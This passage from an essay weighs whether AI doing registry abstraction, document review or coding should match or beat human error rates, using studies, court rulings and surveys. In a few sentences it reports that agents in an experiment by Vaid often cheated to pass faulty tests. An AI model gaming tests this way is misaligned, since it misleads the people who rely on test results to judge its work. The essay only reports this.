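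Studies of AI-assisted abstraction seldom show how many of the AI's errors the reviewers caught, but the study by Neuse and colleagues allows a rough estimate. MedGemma 3's error rate fell from about 31% to 11% after people corrected its output, so the corrections seem to have removed nearly two thirds of the errors.

That result is less reassuring than it looks, because about 25 of the 31 points came from three fields that the model had left empty. Anyone can see that a field is empty. On the fields it did fill in, the model's errors made up only about six points, which is less than the 11% that remained at the end. The reviewers must have entered some wrong values themselves, and the overall figures don't show how many of the model's plausible mistakes they caught. (The two error rates also cover slightly different sets of fields.)

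### An AI checking people's answers

A hospital could reverse the roles and have an AI check its abstractors. Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues tried this in autumn 2024 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (*Expediting data extraction using a large language model*, 2025). A researcher had extracted data from documents about health and urban planning, and the model reviewed the data from 10 of them.

On the original data, the model proposed 53 changes, and the team thought 12 of them might be useful. The team then planted 39 errors, such as wrong publication dates and entries swapped between documents, and the model found two. It confirmed nine of the ten wrong dates as correct. For many of the swapped entries, it cited page numbers as the source of data that the document didn't contain.

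The team tested one old model with a deliberately simple method, giving it five documents at a time and asking it to check everything at once. Current models would very likely find more of the errors. The reviewer in Vaid's experiment rejected 171 of 172 cheats, although spotting forbidden code is quite a different task. But the planted errors revealed a failure that the model's earlier answers gave no sign of, because it had correctly called the data accurate before the errors were added.

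### Measuring the share of errors caught

A hospital can use planted errors to test any second reader, whether a person or an AI:

1. Take records that already have a reference standard, and start from the correct answers.
2. Replace some of them with wrong ones, preferably mistakes the AI really made when the hospital tested it.
3. Mix these records into the reviewer's ordinary work, without revealing which they are.
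4. Count the planted errors that the reviewer corrects, and the right answers that the reviewer makes wrong.
5. Work out the error rate that remains after checking, and compare it with the rate that remains after the hospital's present checks.
6. Keep the altered records out of the registry.

The reviewers should know that the hospital runs such tests from time to time, but not when.

If the AI's error rate is $e$, the reviewer corrects a share $c$ of its errors and turns a share $w$ of its right answers into wrong ones, the error rate that remains is

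$$e(1-c)+w(1-e)$$

In this invented example, each reviewer spoils about 20 right answers per 10,000 fields.

| Process | Errors before checking, per 10,000 fields | Share corrected | Errors after checking, per 10,000 fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, then an abstractor reviews its answers | 300 | 40% | 200 |
| Abstractor, then a second abstractor works separately and they settle differences | 600 | 80% | 140 |
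| Abstractor alone | 600 | No check | 600 |

The AI makes half as many errors as the abstractors, so it meets the human bar on first-pass error rates. After checking, though, the AI's process leaves more errors than two abstractors do. The reviewer would have to correct 60% of the AI's errors to match them. The AI with a reviewer still leaves far fewer errors than abstractors who work unchecked.

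The planted errors have to be as hard to spot as real ones, so they should be believable values. They also have to be about as rare as real ones, because a reviewer who finds five mistakes in the first record will read the second more carefully than usual. With one planted error per 100 fields and 50 fields per record, the hospital would need 200 records to plant 100 errors.

If the reviewer corrects 40 of those 100 planted errors, the true share they catch is probably between 30% and 50%, assuming the misses are independent. In the example, that would leave between about 170 and 230 errors per 10,000 fields, so the AI's process would still be worse than two abstractors. The hospital should also count each type of error separately. A reviewer might fill in nearly every blank but catch only a fifth of the dates taken from the wrong hospital stay, and the overall share would then depend mostly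 on how many errors of each type the hospital had planted.

Planted errors can't represent mistakes that nobody has thought of, so the hospital should also compare a random sample of records that have been through the whole process with a new reference standard, made by people who haven't seen the reviewed answers. At 200 errors per 10,000 fields, a sample of 2,000 fields would contain about 40. If it contained 80, either the AI was making more errors than in the original test or the reviewer was missing more than the planted errors suggested, and reading those errors should show which.

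## Deciding whether matching the human rate is enough

Suppose that, after checking, the AI's work contains no more errors than the abstractors' work, its severe errors are no more common, and its mistakes aren't concentrated in one group of patients. Some people would accept the AI's work. Others would want it to be clearly better than people's work, and others would have accepted it even with a higher error rate than the abstractors'.

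### The case for stopping at parity

A bar stricter than the human error rate can keep the worse process in use. If a hospital fills in 100,000 registry fields a year and rejects an AI with a 4% error rate in favour of abstractors with a 6% rate, the registry will contain 2,000 more errors each year.

American courts have faced the same problem in e-discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side searches its electronic files for documents the other side requested. Lawyers traditionally read all the files. In technology-assisted review, they read only some, and software uses their decisions to classify the rest. Andrew Peck, a federal magistrate judge in New York, approved this method in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe et al* (2012), apparently the first court decision to do so. The law firm summary *Federal Judge Approves Predictive Coding Technology for eDiscovery* quotes him calling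 it a myth that manual review is the "gold standard".

Three years later, in *Rio Tinto PLC v. Vale, S.A. et al* (2015), Peck wrote that it was inappropriate to hold the software to a higher standard than manual review or keyword searches. He reasoned that companies wouldn't use the software if they expected to spend more on arguing about it in court than it saved them. The two companies in the case had already agreed on how to use it, so he wasn't settling a dispute.

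A California court took a similar approach to generative AI in June 2026. LinkedIn used a language model to decide which of 204,444 documents were relevant, while people checked samples of its decisions. The plaintiffs asked for the model's error rate and an estimate of how many relevant documents it missed. Judge Laurel Beeler refused the request because the plaintiffs hadn't identified a specific deficiency (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026, *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles*). She applied the same rules as for older review software. The decision binds no other court, and the plaintiffs never objected to the model making the final decisions, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR*.

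The Rio Tinto and LinkedIn decisions offer less support than they seem to for accepting software that matches the human error rate, because neither decision compared the two rates. A court can treat people and software alike without requiring an error rate for either. As ComplexDiscovery points out, only the side that holds the files can measure what its review missed. A hospital holds its own records, so it can measure error rates for both people and software.

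Better evidence comes from studies of manual review. *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) uses data from a 2009 exercise run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Teams searched 836,165 emails and attachments from Enron, the collapsed energy company, for documents that matched mock legal requests. Law students and professional reviewers read a sample of the same documents. When a team disputed a reviewer's decision, a senior lawyer settled it. The table gives averages over five requests.

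| | Manual review | Software-assisted review |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (share of relevant documents found) | 59.3% | 76.7% |
| Precision (share of selected documents that were relevant) | 31.7% | 84.7% |

The difference in recall could be due to chance, but the difference in precision almost certainly isn't. Results varied a lot between requests. On a request about financial forecasts, professional reviewers found 25% of the relevant documents and the software-assisted team found 87%. On one about football and gambling, there was no meaningful difference.

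Most of the reviewers' misses were plain mistakes. Grossman and Cormack examined 211 relevant documents that reviewers had rejected on two of the requests, and judged that only 4% were debatable. A professional reviewer decided that one email had nothing to do with destroying documents, even though its writer planned to be shredding until 11am.

The same data show that an overall error rate can be a poor bar. On a request about "prepay transactions", only about 2,500 of the 836,165 documents were relevant. The published figures imply that manual reviewers would have made about 37,000 errors on the full collection, or 4.4%, nearly all of them irrelevant documents marked as relevant. Someone who marked every document irrelevant would find none of the relevant ones but would have an error rate of 0.3%, easily beating the reviewers' rate.

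The study shows that software-assisted review can beat manual review, but not that it usually does. Cormack and Grossman chose the two software-assisted teams out of 11 because those two seemed the most likely to beat people, and Cormack helped run one of them. Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues (2021), in *Humans Against the Machines*, also object that people helped the software. On four of the five requests, a person had looked at every document the team selected. The results therefore better support a process like Fairview's, in which an abstractor checks the AI's answers, than one that sends them straight to a registry.

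Mazurowski (2021), in *Do We Expect More from Radiology AI than from Radiologists?*, makes a more general argument for parity. He says we should expect the same of software and radiologists because the purpose is accurate readings, whichever makes them. He points out that in practice software has to match the average radiologist, a standard that nobody applies to individual radiologists and that about half of them would fail. He wants hospitals to test AI rigorously, and to test radiologists too.

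He also suggests letting the AI take over only from below-average readers. Suppose four abstractors share the work equally and have error rates of 2%, 4%, 8% and 10%, and the AI matches their average of 6%.

| Whom the AI replaces | Overall error rate |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 6% |
| All four | 6% |
| The two least accurate | 4.5% |
| The two most accurate | 7.5% |

So an AI that matches the human error rate can make the data better or worse, depending on which abstractors it replaces. To know who is least accurate, the hospital would need a large sample from each abstractor and would have to allow for some of them getting harder records.

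### Reasons to ask for more than parity

Even if an AI only matches the human error rate, it may make the work cheap enough that people do more of it, and the staff who correct errors may not keep up. Suppose abstractors fill in 100,000 fields a year with a 6% error rate, and other staff find and correct 4,000 of the 6,000 errors. That leaves 2% of fields wrong. An AI with the same error rate makes it affordable to fill in 200,000 fields, which contain 12,000 errors. If the staff can still correct only 4,000, 4% of fields stay wrong.

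In general, if the error rate is $e$, the volume is $N$ and staff can correct $K$ errors, the share of fields left wrong is

$$e-\frac{K}{N}$$

To keep the final error rate at 2% with twice the volume, the AI would need a first-pass error rate of 4%, or the hospital would need to do twice as much checking. If nobody corrects the data now, extra volume adds both wrong and right values without changing the error rate.

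Another worry is that AI makes mistakes people don't expect. In a 2025 essay, security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders argued that people have built their safeguards around human mistakes, which tend to happen when someone is tired or at the edge of their knowledge. They argued that language models make mistakes in less predictable places and sound as confident when they are wrong as when they are right.

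The cardiac registry study supports only part of this. The models were least accurate on the questions that needed the most reasoning, roughly where one would expect people to struggle. But they hardly ever declined to answer, even on questions they usually got wrong. An abstractor who is unsure will often ask a colleague, and a hospital that relies on this will need another way to catch the AI's mistakes. A department may check a new abstractor's work closely for three months and then check it less, but that makes less sense for an AI, because its vendor can change it overnight.

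Covidence, which makes software for systematic reviews, describes its grading policy in *How we evaluate AI models for evidence synthesis*. AI that performs as well as people earns only a "Medium" grade, below "High" and "Very High". The company requires a higher grade for tasks where errors matter more or people check the output less. It reasons that human errors vary and a second reviewer catches many of them, while AI tends to repeat one misunderstanding across many records.

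The policy is stricter than it sounds because the human standard is two reviewers who work independently and then agree on an answer. This usually leaves fewer errors than one person working alone.

A lower error rate doesn't stop errors from repeating, so a hospital that can count errors separately for each clinic should do that instead of setting a stricter bar. Covidence has a better reason to set one, because its customers review papers on every subject and it can't test each kind in advance. It also argues that the lower end of a model's performance matters more than the average.

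It may also be unclear who is responsible for the AI's mistakes. Ploug and colleagues (2021) surveyed the Danish public about AI in hospitals, and respondents cared most that doctors keep final responsibility, followed by whether the AI's decisions are explainable and whether anyone has tested it for discrimination. Registry data are less sensitive than a diagnosis, but a hospital's vendor, reviewer and manager could still blame one another for an error.

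Even with a stricter error rate, somebody still has to answer for the errors that remain. American lawyers must sign a statement that they made a reasonable inquiry before handing over documents. ComplexDiscovery suggests that when no person reads most of the files, the inquiry consists of the instructions to the AI, the sampling and the test records. A hospital could similarly name one person who approves the AI's test results and can switch it off.

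The demand for explanations is harder to meet, but people don't meet it very well either. Mazurowski argues that radiologists have little insight into how they reach a decision, and that their explanations can't guarantee they will handle an unusual case correctly. For registry work, the passage that supports an answer is probably more useful than an account of the AI's reasoning, because an abstractor can look up the passage.

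### When a higher error rate is acceptable

Parity can be too strict when a cheap check follows the AI. If a reviewer corrects a share $c$ of the errors and spoils a share $w$ of the right answers, the AI's process leaves no more errors than the present one, with a final error rate of $R$, as long as

$$e\le\frac{R-w}{1-c-w}$$

Suppose the hospital's abstractors work unchecked and get 6% of fields wrong. If a reviewer corrects 60% of the AI's errors and wrongly changes 0.2% of its correct answers, the AI could get up to 14.6% of fields wrong and the final data would be as accurate as the abstractors'. The hospital would still have to confirm that reviewing takes less time than abstracting.

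Whether matching the human rate is enough depends heavily on the reviewer's own mistakes. Keeling and colleagues describe a lawsuit in which lawyers read the documents that software had marked as relevant. Experts then judged a random sample of 1,602 of these documents without knowing the lawyers' decisions.

| | Relevant, according to the experts | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers kept | 1,190 | 194 |
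| Lawyers removed | 57 | 161 |

The lawyers removed 45% of the irrelevant documents, which raised precision from 77.8% to 86.0%. They also removed 4.6% of the relevant ones, which lowered estimated recall from 75% to 71.6%. Overall, the share of wrong decisions fell from 22.2% to 15.7%. (The team had first published a precision gain about twice as large, and corrected it after Grossman and Cormack questioned the figures.)

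But if lawyers with the same habits had checked software that was wrong only 6% of the time, they would have raised the error rate to about 7.6%. A check reduces errors only if

$$e>\frac{w}{c+w}$$

With these lawyers' figures, the software has to be wrong more than 9.2% of the time before checking helps. Abstractors would probably change fewer correct answers to wrong ones, because a date of admission is less open to opinion than the relevance of an email. Still, adding a reviewer won't necessarily improve a hospital's data.

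An AI that is less accurate than experts can also be acceptable if it takes over only the step where people are least accurate. *An International Non-Inferiority Study for the Benchmarking of AI* found that AI was less accurate overall than radiologists at reading routine chest and breast images, but concluded that it could replace trainees in the first reading because its accuracy was comparable with theirs.

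Sometimes nobody would actually carry out the human process that the software is compared with. Nobody is likely to read 836,165 emails for each legal request, so the real alternative to the software is often a keyword search. Grossman and Cormack cite a 1985 study by Blair and Maron in which searchers believed they had found 75% of the relevant documents but had found 20%. Software that found 50% would fall short of the manual reviewers' 59%, but it would find two and a half times the share that those searchers found.

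A researcher with 50,000 old charts and money to abstract only 500 can also accept a looser bar than the human error rate, because most of the charts would otherwise go unabstracted. But systematic errors could lead to a wrong conclusion, which can be worse than no conclusion. Using a looser bar therefore requires stating what the data will be used for and checking that the AI's errors wouldn't reverse the answer.

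### What people say they would accept

When researchers ask people directly, most say they want AI to make fewer errors than humans. In *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023) describe how their Danish hospital began using software to assess knee X-rays for osteoarthritis, and the software got the first patient wrong. The team then asked staff at a morning meeting what error rates would be acceptable for humans and for AI on this task.

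| | People | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate that staff would accept | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| Error rate in an earlier study | 10% to 14% | 13% |

The error rate the staff would accept from people was close to the rate people achieve, but the rate they would accept from AI was about half the AI's real error rate. The poll was informal and had only 44 participants, including secretaries and administrators, and everyone answered the question about people first. The team also excluded one person who would have accepted an error rate of 30% from people and 80% from AI. With that person included, the average accepted rates would be about 11.7% for people and 8.4% for AI, and the difference would probably no longer be statistically significant.

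A 2025 Swedish survey is stronger because it used random samples of 500 physicians and 500 members of the public. Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues (*Acceptable accuracy for medical AI*, 2026) told respondents how well people perform three tasks and asked how many mistakes an AI should be allowed. In one task, a nurse decides which patients with chest pain to refer.

| | Nurse | Physicians' limit for AI | Public's limit for AI |
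|---|---|---|---|
| Missed, of 100 emergencies | 16 | 5 | 0 |
| Referred unnecessarily, of 100 other patients | 66 | 50 | 50 |

Both groups also wanted AI to beat people on the other two tasks. Only 45% of the physicians and 31% of the public replied, so people with strong views may be overrepresented.

No test could prove that an AI meets the public's limit of zero missed emergencies. Even if it caught all 300 emergencies in a test, its true miss rate could still be about 1%. An AI could miss nothing by referring everybody, as Arvidsson points out in the University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians*, but then it would be useless.

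These answers show that people want a stricter limit, but that doesn't make it right. Imagine an AI that misses 10 of 100 emergencies and unnecessarily refers 55 of 100 other patients. It makes fewer errors of both kinds than the nurse, but more of both than either group would accept. If a clinic rejected it for that reason and kept the nurse, it would miss six more emergencies in every 100 and send more healthy people to hospital. The respondents may have had good reasons for caution, such as repeated errors or unclear responsibility, which a clinic can investigate directly. If the only reason is that a machine's mistake feels worse than a person's, it's hard to see how that justifies the extra missed emergencies.

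Preferences can also depend on the question. In *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, patients ranked combinations of features. They cared most about the error rate and whether the result was checked. It mattered little whether a human or an AI made the decision, and hardly at all which of them checked it. This suggests that some people who demand more of AI in the abstract would choose the more accurate option if they had to give something up, although the Swedish and Danish surveys asked different people about different tasks.

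Professionals disagree about the bar as well. In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, 30.3% of the Australian dermatologists surveyed wanted AI to match the best-performing dermatologist, a standard most dermatologists would not meet themselves. By contrast, the introduction to the Swedish study, *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI*, argues that even modestly accurate AI can be worth having if it saves work or gives more people access to care.

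A hospital still has practical reasons to take people's views seriously. Patients who distrust an AI may avoid the hospital, and a scandal could end a project that was reducing errors. The hospital can respond by publishing the human and AI error rates and explaining who checks the work. If it sets a stricter limit to keep people's trust, it should say so and estimate how many extra errors will result from delaying the AI's use.

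### Work without countable fields

A registry form has a fixed number of fields, and most have one right answer. Code and research usually have no fixed number of items to check and no single right answer, so it's less clear what to divide the number of errors by or who decides what counts as an error.

E-discovery lies in between, because the documents are countable but their relevance is a matter of judgement. Grossman and Cormack reanalysed a study in which two professional teams reviewed the same 5,000 documents. The teams agreed on only 28% of the documents that either called relevant. Their precision was 61% and 56% when measured against a standard that used a senior lawyer's rulings on their disagreements, but 20% and 18% when measured against the documents the company had originally handed over. Human precision was about three times as high under the first standard, so a comparison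 with AI means little until somebody has the authority to decide what counts as correct.

Companies often judge code by whatever their systems already record. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reverted (undid) didn't rise. That looks like parity with the firm's earlier work, and it is good evidence that the extra output wasn't mostly junk.

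But if the firm makes twice as many changes and reverts the same share of them, it reverts twice as many. For example, 2 reverted changes out of 100 would become 4 out of 200. Somebody has to deal with each of them, which is the same volume problem that a registry faces.

The share of changes reverted also misses many kinds of error. Developers often fix a fault with another change and leave the original in place. A security hole may go unnoticed for years, and code that works can still be hard to maintain. A revert after a five-minute outage counts the same as one after a loss of customers' data. Reverts depend on someone noticing the problem, so if reviewers have twice as much to read and notice less, the share could stay level while the code gets worse.

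A firm could get closer to a real error rate by randomly sampling changes made with and without AI and having experienced developers look for faults without knowing which changes involved AI. It could also follow every change for a fixed period, count the faults that people trace back to it, and grade them by severity. Some programs allow an exact count, as when Knight and Leveson ran theirs on a million inputs and counted failures per input. Test results alone are less reliable, since Vaid's agents often cheated to pass a faulty test.

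Errors can also be counted in some parts of research. A reviewer can check each calculation in a paper, and whether each cited source supports the claim attached to it. Reviewers can't count errors this way in the choice of question or the interpretation of a surprising result. For those, the nearest equivalent is a blind comparison like GDPval, in which experts choose between an AI's work and a professional's. If they choose the AI's half the time, it has reached a sort of parity. But that result doesn't show how bad the AI's worst work is, and in GDPval a second expert often disagreed with the first.

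Feedback on research is also slower. A registry can check a date against the record the same day, while a mistaken research finding may mislead other people for years before anyone discovers it. For work like this, error counts can justify handing particular steps to AI, such as extracting data or checking calculations, but not yet accepting the whole piece of work because it is "as good as a person's".

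### Choosing a rule

In the table, the error rates are those that remain after each process's usual checks, unless it says otherwise.

| Decision | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Don't automate | Nobody can measure the AI's errors; or it exceeds the cap on severe errors; or its errors would reverse a comparison that people rely on, and nobody can correct for them; or nobody will take responsibility for it |
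| Accept more errors than people make | Nobody would do the work otherwise, and the data are good enough for a stated use; or the savings pay for something worth more than the extra errors. A higher rate before checking is also fine if a tested check brings the final rate down to people's |
| Accept parity | The AI replaces the present process at about the same volume, and its errors are no more serious and no more concentrated in groups that people will compare |
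| Require fewer errors than people make | Volume will outgrow the checks; or the AI will meet kinds of record that nobody can test in advance; or switching is expensive or hard to undo; or the present data aren't good enough for their purpose |

A hospital that requires AI to make fewer errors than people do should be able to explain how it chose the limit. If the reason is volume, it can calculate the limit from how much checking its staff can do. If the registry needs better data, it can base the limit on how the data will be used. A hospital that halves the human rate just to be safe may reject an AI that makes fewer errors than its staff, without gaining anything in return.

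Different fields on one form can call for different decisions. A hospital could let the models in the cardiac study fill in dates of birth, while its abstractors keep recording why each patient came to the catheterisation laboratory. The models were wrong about event timing 38% of the time, so a reviewer who rarely changes a right answer to a wrong one would have to correct about 85% of their errors to match the abstractors' 6% error rate. It may be quicker for the reviewer to fill in that field without the model's answer.
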